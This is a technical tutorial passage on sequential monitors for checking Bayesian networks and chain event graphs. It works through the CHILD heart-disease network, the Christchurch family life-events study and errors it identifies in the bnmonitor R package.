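More than half of the penalty comes from one row of the report table. Over many cases, each row's penalties add up to a total, and the row totals sum to the network's total. This remains true while the network learns if each row has its own independent prior and only matching cases update it. The marginal-likelihood formula from the previous section then gives each row's total directly from its counts.

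The split fails when a variable is missing. The 168 records from Great Ormond Street contain the LVH report but not whether the baby had LVH. Adding up both possibilities gives this baby a probability of 0.22 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.0407 and a penalty of 3.20. Nobody can divide that penalty between the LVH table and the report table. If more babies with pulmonary atresia have negative reports than the network predicts, the expert may have overestimated how often the disease causes LVH or underestimated how often hospitals miss it.

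### Four monitors

Spiegelhalter and colleagues define monitors at three levels, with two versions of the single-variable monitor. In the table, $p_i$ is the network's forecast after $i-1$ cases, and $e_i$ is everything observed on case $i$.

| Monitor | Penalty for case $i$ | What it tests | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | $-\ln p_i(e_i)$ | the whole network | whatever the case contains |
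| Unconditional node | $-\ln p_i(v)$ | the overall frequencies forecast for one variable | the variable |
| Conditional node | $-\ln p_i(v \mid e_i \text{ without } v)$ | how well the rest of the case predicts the variable | the variable and some other findings |
| Parent-child | $-\ln p_i(v \mid \text{parents})$, for cases with one particular set of parent values | one row of one table | the variable and all its parents |

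For a baby with pulmonary atresia, the unconditional penalty for disease is −ln 0.22 = 1.51. If the only other finding is a positive LVH report, the network raises the probability of pulmonary atresia to 0.64, so the conditional penalty is 0.45. An X-ray report of reduced blood flow to the lungs and a low reading for lower-body oxygen raise the probability further, to 0.76, and the penalty falls to 0.27.

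Only the parent-child penalties add up to the global penalty. In a network consisting of a yes-or-no variable with probability 0.5 and an exact copy of it, the global penalty is 0.693 per case. The unconditional penalties add up to 1.386 because they count the same outcome twice, and the conditional penalties add up to zero because each variable determines the other.

Z can be calculated for the node and parent-child monitors as for any other series of forecasts. For the global monitor, the expected penalty is an average over every possible case, which is laborious to compute unless the data are complete or the network is small. The global monitor is therefore mainly useful for comparing networks. For the conditional monitor, a modified version of the usual algorithm leaves out each variable in turn in a single run, so a separate calculation for each one is unnecessary.

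Cowell and colleagues tested monitors of this kind in a simulation study and reported that the monitors were effective at finding faults in both the graph and the probabilities.

### Working from the top of the graph down

A sensible order is to compare whole networks first, then check the variables from the top of the graph down, and then look at the rows of the conditional probability table for any variable that fits badly. The check starts at the top because a wrong probability there distorts the unconditional forecasts for the variables below it.

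Suppose a network has a single arrow, from infection to fever. It correctly gives fever a probability of 0.9 with an infection and 0.1 without, but it gives infection a probability of 0.2 when the true frequency is 0.4. Of 200 patients, 80 have an infection and 84 have a fever, while the network's probabilities imply 40 and 52. Unconditional Z is 7.1 for infection and 5.2 for fever, even though the fever table is right. Someone who started with the fever node might change its table and make the network worse. Changing the probability of infection to 0.4 brings both scores to zero.

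The conditional monitor for infection almost misses this fault, with a Z of 0.87. The forecast of infection is too low both for patients with a fever (0.69 instead of 0.86) and for those without (0.03 instead of 0.07). The two errors largely cancel in the logarithmic score because the forecasts lie on opposite sides of 0.5.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues expect a bad conditional score to be better evidence of a fault in the structure once the unconditional scores look reasonable. Suppose 30 percent of patients have a disease, and two laboratories test the same blood sample and always agree. The test is positive for 80 percent of patients with the disease and 20 percent of the others. The network has an arrow from the disease to each result but none between the results, so it treats them as independent evidence. If the counts for 200 patients match these frequencies exactly, every unconditional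 and parent-child Z is zero. But after two positive results the network gives the disease a probability of 87 percent, while 63 percent of such patients (48 of 76) have it. After two negative results it gives 3 percent, while 10 percent have it. The conditional Z for disease is 7.9.

Some missing arrows leave every Z at zero. If the network for infection and fever had no arrow but the right overall frequencies of 0.40 and 0.42, no node or parent-child monitor would show a fault, yet adding the arrow would reduce the total penalty for fever from 136.1 to 65.0. Only a comparison with another network can reveal such a missing arrow, which is a good reason to start with that comparison.

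Rows often have too few cases to check individually. An earlier project at Great Ormond Street covered 648 combinations of 27 diseases and 24 questions, with data on only 200 babies. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013), in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, therefore grouped the scores by disease and then by question. The experts knew how heart rate varied between diseases but were much less reliable on the appearance of the lungs in X-rays. They had also given a probability of zero to 74 findings that then occurred. The project used the Brier score, which limits the penalty for such errors, whereas the total logarithmic score would have been infinite.

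Parent-child monitors cannot check hidden variables, which makes faults harder to locate. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* develops measures of misfit for networks used to infer what a student knows from observable answers. The results suggest that measures for the whole network and for each observable variable can help locate faults involving the hidden variables.

### The heart-disease network, variable by variable

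Before using real data, the team ran typical made-up cases through CHILD and changed 13 of the 114 rows to make it behave reasonably. The data from 168 babies then gave these values of Z.

| Variable | Babies | Unconditional, learning | Unconditional, fixed | Conditional, learning | Conditional, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth asphyxia | 120 | 1.96 | 5.78 | 0.38 | 1.55 |
| Disease | 168 | 2.61 | 5.93 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
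| Age at presentation | 165 | −0.59 | −3.39 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| Sick | 168 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| LVH report | 141 | 0.06 | −4.11 | −1.17 | −3.01 |
| Lower-body oxygen | 45 | −0.98 | −1.39 | −2.13 | −2.26 |
| Upper-body oxygen | 120 | 0.36 | 1.96 | −1.91 | −1.22 |
| Carbon dioxide | 146 | −1.55 | −5.57 | −1.25 | −5.10 |
| X-ray report | 168 | 0.99 | −1.89 | −0.98 | −2.74 |
| Grunting report | 165 | −0.62 | −3.79 | −0.52 | −3.99 |

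Birth asphyxia is at the top of the graph. It affected 31 of the 120 babies with a record of it, or 26 percent. With a fixed forecast of 10 percent, the expected number of cases would be 12, with a standard deviation of 3.29. The score would then be (31 − 12)/3.29 = 5.78, which matches the table.

Asphyxia is a parent of the disease node, which also has a high unconditional score. CHILD's starting probability for persistent foetal circulation was about 5 percent, but 15 percent of the 141 babies with an LVH report had it. Correcting the frequency of asphyxia would raise the forecast only to about 7 percent, so the disease table also needs correcting, including the expert's row for babies with asphyxia discussed in the previous section.

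The score of −4.11 for the LVH report shows how such errors affect nodes further down the graph. CHILD's fixed probabilities implied about 40 positive reports among the 141 babies, but there were 18. The expected number was so high partly because pulmonary atresia, the one disease that usually causes LVH, had a probability of 22 percent in the model, when only 13 of the babies (9 percent) had it. With the actual number of babies with each disease, the same LVH and report tables imply about 27 positive reports, so more than half of the gap comes from the disease forecasts. The wrong disease frequency therefore contributed at least as much to this score as cautious probabilities, which the team gives as the reason for the many negative scores.

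Learning removes most of the large scores. The team cites two that remain, the conditional scores for the two oxygen readings (−2.13 and −1.91), as a reason to examine that part of the graph. This evidence is fairly weak, because about one of the 20 scores in the two learning columns would fall outside ±1.96 by chance even in a sound network, and the lower-body score is based on only 45 babies.

The reference prior would have forecast better than the expert in three of the 21 parent-child monitors reported. The highest Z, 2.44, was for whether babies with lung disease would be sick. The expert had put the chance at 70 percent, but 6 of 16 were sick. Even there, the reference prior's total penalty was only 0.02 lower, because the expert had given a wide range and the network could adapt quickly.

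We cannot tell from the monitors whether the expert was wrong about babies in general or only about those who reached the hospital. Paediatricians decide which babies to refer, and their choices can change the frequencies of both asphyxia and disease among the babies referred. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest adding a variable for whether a case was selected, so that the rest of the network can describe unselected babies.

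### Comparing whole networks

The team used the global totals to compare CHILD, with learning and the expert's priors, against three other models. One was CHILD with its probabilities fixed. The other two were *naive* networks, which treat the findings as independent of each other once the disease is known. One of these started from the expert's beliefs and the other from reference priors.

The expert had never given probabilities for a naive network, so the team calculated them from CHILD, using the probabilities it implied for each finding given each disease. Both networks therefore start with compatible probabilities, and the comparison is mainly between their structures. The strength of their priors also has to match, and there is no single obvious way to do that.

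The benefit of learning began to show after about 25 babies. The naive network with the expert's priors began badly and overtook the fixed version of CHILD after about 52 babies, but it fell steadily further behind the learning version. By Jeffreys's rule of thumb, the evidence for the more detailed structure was decisive after only 11 babies. The expert's knowledge mattered less as data accumulated, and after about 120 babies the naive network with reference priors had almost caught up with the one with the expert's priors.

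### Why a better penalty can go with fewer correct diagnoses

The global total measures how well a network predicts all the findings, including X-ray reports and grunting, but a doctor mostly wants to know the disease. The team therefore also compared the conditional penalties for disease and counted how often the most probable disease was correct.

| Network | Total penalty for disease | Average probability given to the true disease | Correct, out of 168 |
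|---|---|---|---|
| CHILD, expert's priors, learning | 156.3 | 0.40 | 110 |
| CHILD, expert's priors, fixed | 197.4 | 0.31 | 99 |
| Naive, expert's priors, learning | 172.4 | 0.36 | 113 |
| Naive, reference priors, learning | 176.4 | 0.35 | 111 |

The averages are geometric means, $e^{-S/168}$, where $S$ is the total penalty. (The paper leaves out the minus sign.)

CHILD has a clearly lower penalty than the naive network, but its better probabilities did not lead to more correct diagnoses. It diagnosed three fewer of the 168 babies correctly, a difference too small to rank the networks by accuracy.

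The number of correct diagnoses depends only on which disease the network ranks as most probable. In the example with two laboratories, a network that treated the results as copies would give the disease a probability of 0.63 after two positives, while the faulty network gives it 0.87. Both would diagnose the disease after positive results and rule it out after negative ones, so both would classify 160 of the 200 patients correctly. The total penalty is 111.0 for the faulty network and 89.4 for the other.

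Cautious probabilities can also make a network's diagnoses wrong. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that CHILD's conservative probabilities weakened the findings' effect, so the rarer diseases often failed to become the most probable. Suppose a rare disease starts at odds of 1 to 8 against a common one, and the findings are really 10 times as probable under the rare disease. The probability of the rare disease should rise to 10/18 = 0.56. If the network treats the findings as only 6 times as probable, it rises to 6/14 = 0.43, and the common disease remains more probable. When the baby has the rare disease, this turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong one but adds only 0.26 to the penalty.

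All four networks did worse than the hospital's simple algorithm, which diagnosed 132 of these babies correctly. The Great Ormond Street doctors diagnosed 114 correctly and the referring paediatricians 76. However, the networks' counts include the early cases, when they had learned very little. On 87 further babies, a fully trained version of CHILD got 64 right, about the same proportion as the algorithm on earlier data. The best network that a computer had built from the data alone got 63 right.

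Which measure matters more depends on how the doctors use the answer. If they act only on the leading diagnosis, they need the count, ideally with more weight on the more dangerous mistakes. If they weigh the risks of several treatments, they need good probabilities for all six diseases.

### Family life events in Christchurch

Wilkerson and Smith applied the same monitors to a Bayesian network for the Christchurch Health and Development Study, which followed children in New Zealand for five years. The network has four variables: the family's social background, its economic status, the number of stressful life events it faced (low, average or high) and whether the child went into hospital. It started from weak priors and learned from the data.

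| Variable | Unconditional Z | Conditional Z |
|---|---|---|
| Social background | 1.708 | 0.174 |
| Economic status | 0.582 | −1.560 |
| Life events | 2.953 | 2.454 |
| Hospital admission | 0.340 | −0.450 |

Only life events exceeded 1.96. The parent-child monitors then showed an especially poor fit for families with both a low social background and low economic status. Wilkerson and Smith take this as a sign that an event tree would suit the data better.

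The scores alone do not establish that. The network already had a separate row for families low on both measures and updated it as it processed the families, so a constant error in the probabilities would have faded. A Z of nearly 3 is more likely to come from surprises before the counts had settled, or from a change between the earlier and later families in the file. Rerunning the monitor with the families in another order, chosen in advance, would help distinguish between these explanations.

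The total penalty for the network was 2,495.01. Wilkerson and Smith report it as −2,495.01, which is the log marginal likelihood. Anyone comparing this total with another network's needs to check the sign, because a lower penalty means a higher log marginal likelihood and so a better score.

### Running the monitors in R

*bnmonitor* (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2024) is a free package for the statistical language R that provides these monitors. It can save a lot of work, but the September 2024 release has errors that can reverse a conclusion.

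*Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* demonstrates the working order on medical records of 392 women, with nine two-valued variables. The global monitor gives each variable's contribution to the total penalty. Family history of diabetes has one of the highest contributions, 272.6, so the paper investigates it further, and its node monitors show a good fit. The data split this variable at its median, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would have almost the same penalty, 392 × 0.693 = 271.7. The high contribution therefore only means that the network can hardly predict the variable. The diabetes test contributes less, 214.0, but its unconditional monitor looks suspect after about the 300th woman.

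The parent-child monitors trace this fault to one combination of glucose level and body mass index. The paper's text describes this combination as low glucose with a high index, but the plot it cites is labelled low glucose and low index. A search algorithm had chosen the network's arrows using all 392 records, so the forecasts were not strictly prequential and probably look better than they should.

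The paper gives the formulas with the right signs, but the package's help pages leave out the minus sign in the expected penalty. Anyone who followed them would add the expected penalty instead of subtracting it. For 100 forecasts of 0.7 with 70 successes, Z would be 31 instead of 0. The code for the sequential monitors has the correct sign.

The function for a quick survey of all the variables has a more serious error. According to *R/final_node_monitor.R*, it scores only the last case in the data. The calculation itself, in *R/aux_node.R*, lacks a pair of brackets and returns

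$$S - \frac{E}{\sqrt{V}} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{S-E}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

One of the package's worked examples uses 50 cases from Asia, a standard artificial data set on lung disease. The table shows how the missing brackets change the unconditional scores. The probabilities in the second column are the ones that reproduce the printed scores.

| Variable | Probability given to the last patient's value | Score printed | Correct score |
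|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.40 | −2.47 | 1.22 |
| Bronchitis | 0.44 | −4.91 | 1.13 |
| Lung cancer | 0.18 | 0.91 | 2.13 |

The example presents smoking and bronchitis as badly fitted by the network because their scores exceed 1.96 in absolute value. With the brackets in place, only lung cancer of the three scores above 1.96. Even that would not be evidence of a fault, since a value with a probability of 0.18 occurs in 18 percent of cases. The threshold of 1.96 also makes no sense for a single outcome. The help page *final node monitor* shows a score of −16.66 for social background in the Christchurch data, although the correct score for a single two-valued outcome cannot be below −1.

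The Asia example also compares two networks that differ only in whether an arrow runs from smoking to shortness of breath. The package prints a penalty of zero for shortness of breath under both, so the penalties don't distinguish the two networks. The zeros come from an error in *aux global*, which looks up a variable's number of values by its position in a list, even though the network and the data list the variables in different orders. For shortness of breath, the code reads the entry for tuberculosis. None of the 50 patients had tuberculosis, so the code treats shortness of breath as having only one possible value. Putting the data columns in the same order as the network's variables avoids the error.

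Two other details affect the sequential monitors:

- *R/seq_node_monitor.R* fits the network to cases 1 to $i$ before scoring case $i$, so each outcome helps to set its own forecast. If the first positive result comes from the tenth patient, the function gives it a probability of 0.1, when the nine earlier patients alone would have suggested zero. It also skips any step at which a value has probability 0 or 1.
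- *parent child monitor* does forecast one step ahead, from a Dirichlet prior and the earlier cases. But when the user names several parents, it selects cases by the last one only. A request for women with low glucose and a high body mass index returns all the women with a high index. Filtering the data by the other parents beforehand solves this.

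## Finding the badly fitting part of an event tree

The network monitors for the Christchurch study indicated that life events was the badly fitting variable, and Wilkerson and Smith suggested using an event tree instead. Their tree orders the study's four variables as social background, economic status, life events and hospital admission. Barclay, Hutton and Smith (2013) had already fitted this tree to the 890 children with complete records in *Refining a Bayesian Network using a Chain Event Graph*. The proportions in their tables are precise enough to recover most of the counts for life events.

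| Social background | Economic status | Families | Few events (0–5) | Average (6–9) | Many (10 or more) | Share with many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High (237) or low (270) | 507 | 234 | 176 | 97 | 19% |
| Low | High | 46 | 21 | 14 | 11 | 24% |
| Low | Low | 337 | 74 | 105 | 158 | 47% |

In what follows, a label such as high/low gives the social background first and the economic status second.

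### Independence that holds only in some contexts

Among families with a low social background, economic status is associated with a large difference in life events. Among those with a high social background, life events are independent of economic status in the graph that Barclay and colleagues found by computer search. This is *context-specific independence*, which the graph of an ordinary Bayesian network cannot show. If the network has an arrow from economic status to life events, the table for life events has a separate row for each of the four combinations of social background and economic status, and the graph cannot show that two rows are equal. If it has no such arrow, economic status cannot directly affect life events for any family.

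An event tree expresses the equality by putting the two situations in the same stage. The searched graph also puts the low/high families in that stage, so three of the four combinations share one set of probabilities. *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* (2025) lists other patterns that stages can express, including partial independence, where some but not all of a variable's values give the same probabilities for another variable. In the London homicide tree, for example, only two of the three methods of killing share a stage for the victim's sex.

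Each of these equalities can be wrong. If all four combinations shared a stage, the forecast probability of many life events would settle near 30 percent for everyone, which is too high for 553 families and too low for the other 337. The opposite mistake is to separate situations that behave alike. The forecast for the 46 low/high families would then use data from only those 46, when it could have used data from all 553. A model can also wrongly merge situations into one position even though they belong in the same stage.

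Search algorithms make such mistakes too. The usual one, agglomerative hierarchical clustering, starts with every situation in its own stage. It repeatedly merges the two stages whose merger most improves the score, and stops when no merger improves it. The twelve situations for hospital admission can be grouped in 4,213,597 ways, but the algorithm compares at most 286 mergers, so it can miss the best grouping. Strong and Smith (2022), in *Scalable Model Selection for Staged Trees*, also warn that a stage with many cases can absorb sparse situations that do not belong in it.

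Wilkerson and Smith designed five monitors for these errors, to be used from the coarsest to the finest.

| Monitor | What it checks | What its forecasts use |
|---|---|---|
| Global | the whole graph | earlier cases |
| Staging | the grouping of situations for one variable | earlier cases |
| Position | the forecasts at one position | earlier cases |
| Leave-one-out | whether a situation fits the rest of its stage | all cases in the stage's other situations |
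| Situation order | the same, with the situations in a chosen order | cases in the situations earlier in that order |

The first three monitors are prequential if someone fixes the graph before the data arrive. In the Christchurch example, the search algorithm chose its graph using all 890 families, so these monitors probably make that graph look better than it should. The leave-one-out monitor is not prequential. The situation-order monitor is sequential, but it goes through the situations in order rather than the cases as they arrived.

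### The whole graph

The global monitor is the total penalty for all the data. With a Dirichlet prior for each stage, it is

$$G = \sum_u\left[\ln\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_u+n_u)}{\Gamma(\alpha_u)} - \sum_k \ln\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_{uk}+n_{uk})}{\Gamma(\alpha_{uk})}\right],$$

where $\alpha_{uk}$ is the prior count for branch $k$ of stage $u$, $n_{uk}$ is the number of cases that took that branch, and $\alpha_u$ and $n_u$ are their sums over the branches. This is the marginal-likelihood formula for the rows of a network, with stages in place of rows. When situations share a stage, both their prior counts and their cases add up.

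For the searched Christchurch graph, G is 2,478.49. The counts above, with a total prior count of 3 spread evenly over the tree, give 611.2 for social background, 497.2 for economic status and 943.7 for life events, which leaves 426.4 for hospital admission.

Wilkerson and Smith compare this graph with the Bayesian network and with another chain event graph derived from the network. They print the same total, 2,495.01, for the network and the derived graph. This cannot be right, because equal totals would give a Bayes factor of 1, and they report a factor of more than two million. The Bayes factors are consistent with the following totals.

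| Model | Total penalty printed | Total penalty implied | Bayes factor over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 2,495.01 | 2,495.01 | 1 |
| Graph derived from the network | 2,495.01 | 2,480.31 | 2,421,748 |
| Graph found by search | 2,478.49 | 2,478.49 | 14,946,684 |

The natural logarithm of 2,421,748 is 14.70, which is the gap between 2,495.01 and 2,480.31. The two chain event graphs differ by only 1.82, so the data are about 6.2 times as probable under the searched graph, the factor that Wilkerson and Smith report. They call this "strong evidence", which is too generous, since strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale starts at a factor of 10. Someone who thought the two graphs equally likely beforehand would now give the searched one a probability of 86 percent. The algorithm also picked this graph for its high score on the same data, so a small lead is weaker evidence than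 it would be for a graph chosen in advance.

The factors in the millions depend on which network is the reference. Barclay and colleagues compared the same searched graph with the best-scoring Bayesian network for these variables and obtained a factor of 79,698. The ratio of 14,946,684 to this factor suggests that the best-scoring network beats the one Wilkerson and Smith used by a factor of nearly 190. The smaller figure, which is still decisive, is a fairer measure of what the event tree adds.

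Splitting the global total by stage can locate a fault directly. Calley and Williamson compare two models for 2,229 London homicides, using a larger version of their tree that includes shootings and domestic abuse. One model has priors set by hand. The other has a uniform prior for every stage and a grouping found by search, and its total penalty is 48.3 lower. They do not trace the reason for the difference.

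The breakdown by stage points to the first branching, the method of killing. The hand-set prior has counts of 200 for blunt implements, 1,000 for knives, 400 for physical assaults and 100 for shootings. It therefore carries the weight of 1,700 earlier cases, 6 percent of them shootings, but shootings made up 15 percent of the data. A uniform prior with a count of 1 for each method would reduce the penalty at this stage from 2,388.7 to 2,318.9. The saving of 69.7 is more than the gap between the models, so replacing that one prior would put the hand-set model ahead by about 21.

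### The grouping of situations

The staging monitor compares the assumed grouping of situations for one variable with the alternatives. Let $U$ be a grouping with prior probability $\pi(U)$. Before case $m$, its probability is

$$P(U \mid y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}) = \frac{\pi(U)\,p(y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}\mid U)}{\sum_{U'}\pi(U')\,p(y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}\mid U')}.$$

The term $p(y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}\mid U)$ is the marginal likelihood under that grouping. The checker plots the probability of each grouping against the number of cases. If an alternative becomes more probable than the assumed grouping and remains so, Wilkerson and Smith recommend adopting it. If no grouping becomes clearly the most probable, the right one may not be among the candidates, or the process may switch between groupings over time.

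The sum covers only the assumed grouping and those one merger or split away from it. For life events, the searched graph keeps the low/low families apart and puts the other three combinations together. Four of the 14 other possible groupings are one merger or split away from this one. The counts give the penalties for two of those four and for one grouping that is further away.

| Grouping for life events | Moves away | Penalty |
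|---|---|---|
| low/low alone, the other three together | 0 | 943.7 |
| high/high with high/low, the other two each alone | 1 | 948.5 |
| all four together | 1 | 980.3 |
| high/high with high/low, low/high with low/low | 2 | 949.5 |

By the end of the data, the assumed grouping is about 130 times as well supported as the one that gives the 46 low/high families their own stage. Pooling all four combinations has almost no support. The last row is the grouping in the best-scoring Bayesian network, in which economic status has no direct effect on life events. The assumed grouping is about 350 times as well supported as that one, which accounts for part of the 79,698. A staging monitor started from the searched graph would never make this comparison, because the network's grouping is two moves away.

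The other two neighbours each separate one group of families, high/high or high/low, from the shared stage. Wilkerson and Smith report that the grouping found by the search remained the most probable throughout the data.

For the graph derived from the network, by contrast, the grouping clearly preferred by the end put high/low with low/high and left the other two combinations ungrouped. Early on, the monitor could not separate it from two other groupings, one pairing high/high with high/low and the other pairing high/high with low/high. Wilkerson and Smith see this early uncertainty as a sign that another grouping might fit the data better.

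The list of candidates probably explains why the two monitors favoured different groupings on the same data. The derived graph has four positions for life events, and all three groupings named for it are one merger away from keeping all four combinations apart. The searched grouping is two mergers away, so it was apparently not a candidate. A checker can move to the winning grouping, run the monitor again from there, and repeat until the assumed grouping wins. Even then, a better grouping may be several moves away. For hospital admission, the searched graph has stages of two, five and five situations, so it has only 34 neighbours among more than four million groupings.

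### The forecasts at each position

The position monitor works like the parent-child monitor of a network. It takes only the cases that reach position $w$, and its penalty for a case that then follows branch $k$ is

$$-\ln p_m(k \mid w),$$

where $p_m$ is the forecast based on the first $m-1$ cases. The checker standardises the total to obtain Z in the usual way.

In the searched graph, the shared stage for life events contains two positions, one for families with a high social background and one for the low/high families. Among families with few life events, the chance of hospital admission is 9 percent for those with a high social background and 21 percent for the low/high families. Monitoring the two positions separately could show that the forecasts of life events fit one group but not the other.

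Wilkerson and Smith found the position monitors for life events acceptable in both graphs. They call this a substantive improvement on the network, where the unconditional Z for life events was 2.95. However, that Z pools all the families, while each position monitor covers only families with particular backgrounds. A like-for-like comparison would use the network's parent-child monitors. The worst of these was for the low/low families, which have their own row in the network and their own stage in both graphs. All three models therefore forecast these families' life events from the same earlier families. With similar priors, Z should be almost the same in each model, so regrouping the other families cannot have repaired a fault in this row.

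A conditional version forecasts the branch taken at a position from everything else known about the case. Wilkerson and Smith show only the unconditional version because, they say, the two agree in their examples. But the two seem to differ for life events if the hospital outcome counts as part of the case. In Barclay and colleagues' tables, a family with a high social background has a 0.196 probability of many life events, and this rises to 0.31 if we also know that the child went into hospital.

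If the unconditional position monitor fails but the conditional one passes, Wilkerson and Smith recommend continuing to use the model with caution. If both fail, they advise considering other models. The fault may lie at a later branching.

### Situations that do not belong in their stage

The most detailed monitors check the situations within a stage. The leave-one-out monitor removes one situation, forecasts its outcomes from the rest of the stage, and compares the forecast with what happened. For example, 97 of the 507 families with a high social background had many life events. With the prior counts included, the forecast is that 8.8 of the 46 low/high families would have many life events, and 11 did.

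Wilkerson and Smith also give the monitor as a score,

$$Q = \ln f(\text{stage without the situation}) - \ln f(\text{whole stage}),$$

where $f$ is the marginal likelihood of the stage's data. They expect Q to reveal whether the stage would be better off without the situation, and they report values very close to zero. But with the same prior in both terms, as in their formula, Q is just the total penalty for the removed situation's cases when the rest of the stage forecasts them. This is always positive and grows with the number of cases. For the 46 low/high families it is 49.3, or 1.07 per family, which is an ordinary penalty for an outcome with three categories. The printed formula and the reported values therefore do not match.

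To find out whether the situation belongs in the stage, the checker should compare the shared stage with a split one. In the table of groupings, giving the low/high families their own stage raises the penalty by 4.8, so the data favour leaving them in the shared stage.

Leave-one-out results for different situations are not independent evidence, because each situation helps to set the forecasts for the others. If one has an unusually low rate, it pulls down the forecasts for the rest, which then appear to have unusually high rates. Wilkerson and Smith found that forecasts based on the rest of the stage overestimate the number of high/high families with many life events and underestimate the number for high/low and low/high families. A single difference between the situations could easily produce all three results.

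The situation-order monitor avoids this circularity. The checker puts the situations in a meaningful order, such as from most to least advantaged, and forecasts each from those before it. Suppose the category of interest is many life events. Let $a$ be its prior count plus the number of earlier families with many events, and let $b$ be the corresponding total for all other families. If the next situation has $n$ families, the probability that exactly $y$ of them have many life events follows the *beta-binomial distribution*:

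$$P(y) = \binom{n}{y}\,\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}\,\frac{\Gamma(a+y)\,\Gamma(b+n-y)}{\Gamma(a+b+n)}.$$

The formula in Wilkerson and Smith's paper has $\Gamma(a+b+y)$ in the last denominator, which must be a misprint. With $a=b=1$ and two families, the correct formula gives a probability of 1/3 for each of the counts 0, 1 and 2. The printed formula gives 2, 1 and 1/3, but a probability cannot be greater than 1.

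For the low/high families, $a$ is 97.75, $b$ is 411.5 and $n$ is 46. These values give a probability of 0.098 that exactly 11 families had many life events, close to the 0.102 that Wilkerson and Smith report. A slightly different prior could explain the small difference, and the two results are close enough to suggest that their calculation did not use the misprinted formula.

### Do the high-status families belong in the shared stage?

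Wilkerson and Smith applied both situation monitors to the shared stage for life events, after the staging and position monitors had shown no problem with it. The leave-one-out plot suggested that the high/high families had many life events less often than expected from the rest of the stage. In the ordered check, the forecast from the high/high families gave a probability of 0.028 to the observed number of high/low families with many life events. Wilkerson and Smith concluded that the two situations are not exchangeable, so the high/high families should not share the stage.

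The evidence is weaker than 0.028 suggests, because that is the probability of one exact count out of 271 possible counts, and even the most likely count would have had a probability of only about 0.04. The neighbours in the staging monitor also include a grouping that separates the high/high families, and this grouping was never preferred.

The staging monitor, however, covers all three levels of life events together, while the situation monitors cover only whether the number is high. A difference at one level can be hidden by similarities at the others. Strong and Smith avoid this by splitting the branching into two steps, first into many events or not, and then into average or few. On the same 890 children, this scored better than the original three-way branching.

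Their search put the high/high families whose child had not been admitted to hospital into a stage of their own, with the lowest chance of many life events. It put the high/high families whose child had been admitted into the middle group of three, together with families that had one disadvantage and no admission. This supports Wilkerson and Smith's conclusion for most of the high/high families, but it is not independent confirmation because the data come from the same children.

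Strong and Smith also put hospital admission before life events in the tree. *Equivalence Classes of Staged Trees* (2015) finds that the data support this order better than the one Wilkerson and Smith assumed, although it warns against reading a causal or chronological order into the result. Barclay and colleagues instead swapped economic status and life events, which hardly changed the score, with a Bayes factor of 1.27 in favour of the original order. The staging, position and situation monitors all assume the tree's order, so the checker has to test that order by comparing the global totals of differently ordered trees.

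The ordered check found no clear fault in the stages for hospital admission, where the counts had probabilities between 0.050 and 0.272. For a few situations, however, the leave-one-out plots showed admission rates outside the expected range, and Wilkerson and Smith advise caution with those forecasts.

### Software and later work

Wilkerson and Smith have published their code for these monitors as *cegmonitor*, with the Christchurch example and a simulated one about radicalisation in prison. The *bnmonitor* package described in the previous section covers only Bayesian networks, but its documentation paper recommends considering a context-specific model when a parent-child monitor fails. The table, based on Calley and Williamson, compares four packages for building event trees.

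| Package | Language | Trees with missing branches | User can set all groupings | User can set all priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ceg | R | no | no | no |
| stagedtrees | R | yes | yes | no |
| cegpy | Python | yes | no | yes |
| stCEG | R | yes | yes | yes |

*The R Package stagedtrees for Structural Learning of Stratified Staged Trees* (Carli and Leonelli, 2020) describes several search algorithms, which help users check whether a grouping depends on the method that found it. *cegpy* (2022) has only agglomerative clustering, but it can update a tree's probabilities when part of a case is known, which the conditional position monitor requires.

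Any package that reports the log marginal likelihood is enough for the global and staging monitors. The checker fixes the groupings and priors, scores the first 100 cases, then the first 200, and so on, and plots the differences between models. In *stCEG*, the summary flags stages whose effective sample size, which is the number of cases plus the prior counts, is below 100. The suggested remedy is a stronger prior, which would remove the flag without adding evidence, so the checker should look at the number of cases alone. Calley and Williamson warn that when a stage has few cases, its score may reflect the prior more than the data.

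Much of the later research concerns new kinds of tree and better ways to find the stages. *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (2026) proposes another clustering method, and *Staged trees for discrete longitudinal data* (2024) applies the models to repeated measurements. Wilkerson's Warwick thesis, *Customising Structure of Graphical Models* (2020), partly covers how to read independence from a chain event graph. Shenvi's *Non-Stratified Chain Event Graphs* (2021) develops dynamic versions for processes that unfold over time. Wilkerson and Smith expect their monitors to suit dynamic graphs because the data are then ordered by time.

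Checking the stages matters even more when a tree is used to estimate the effect of a treatment, as in *Staged Event Trees for Transparent Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025). If a search puts treated and untreated patients of the same kind into one stage for recovery, the estimated effect for those patients is zero, whatever difference the data show. With few patients of that kind, a search can easily merge the two situations even if the treatment works. Before reporting that a treatment has no effect in some group, an analyst should score the tree again with the two situations in separate stages.

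## Checking after every outcome without raising false alarms

The 1.96 threshold for Z is valid for only one check, at a time fixed in advance. Z rises and falls as outcomes arrive, so each extra check adds another chance that it will cross the threshold and raise a false alarm. Reading many monitors also makes a false alarm more likely.

### How quickly false alarms build up

The 1978 paper *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance that a test at the 5 percent level raises at least one false alarm when it is repeated at equal intervals as normally distributed data accumulate.

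| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |
| unlimited | 1 |

Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. The rate here is lower because successive tests share most of their data.

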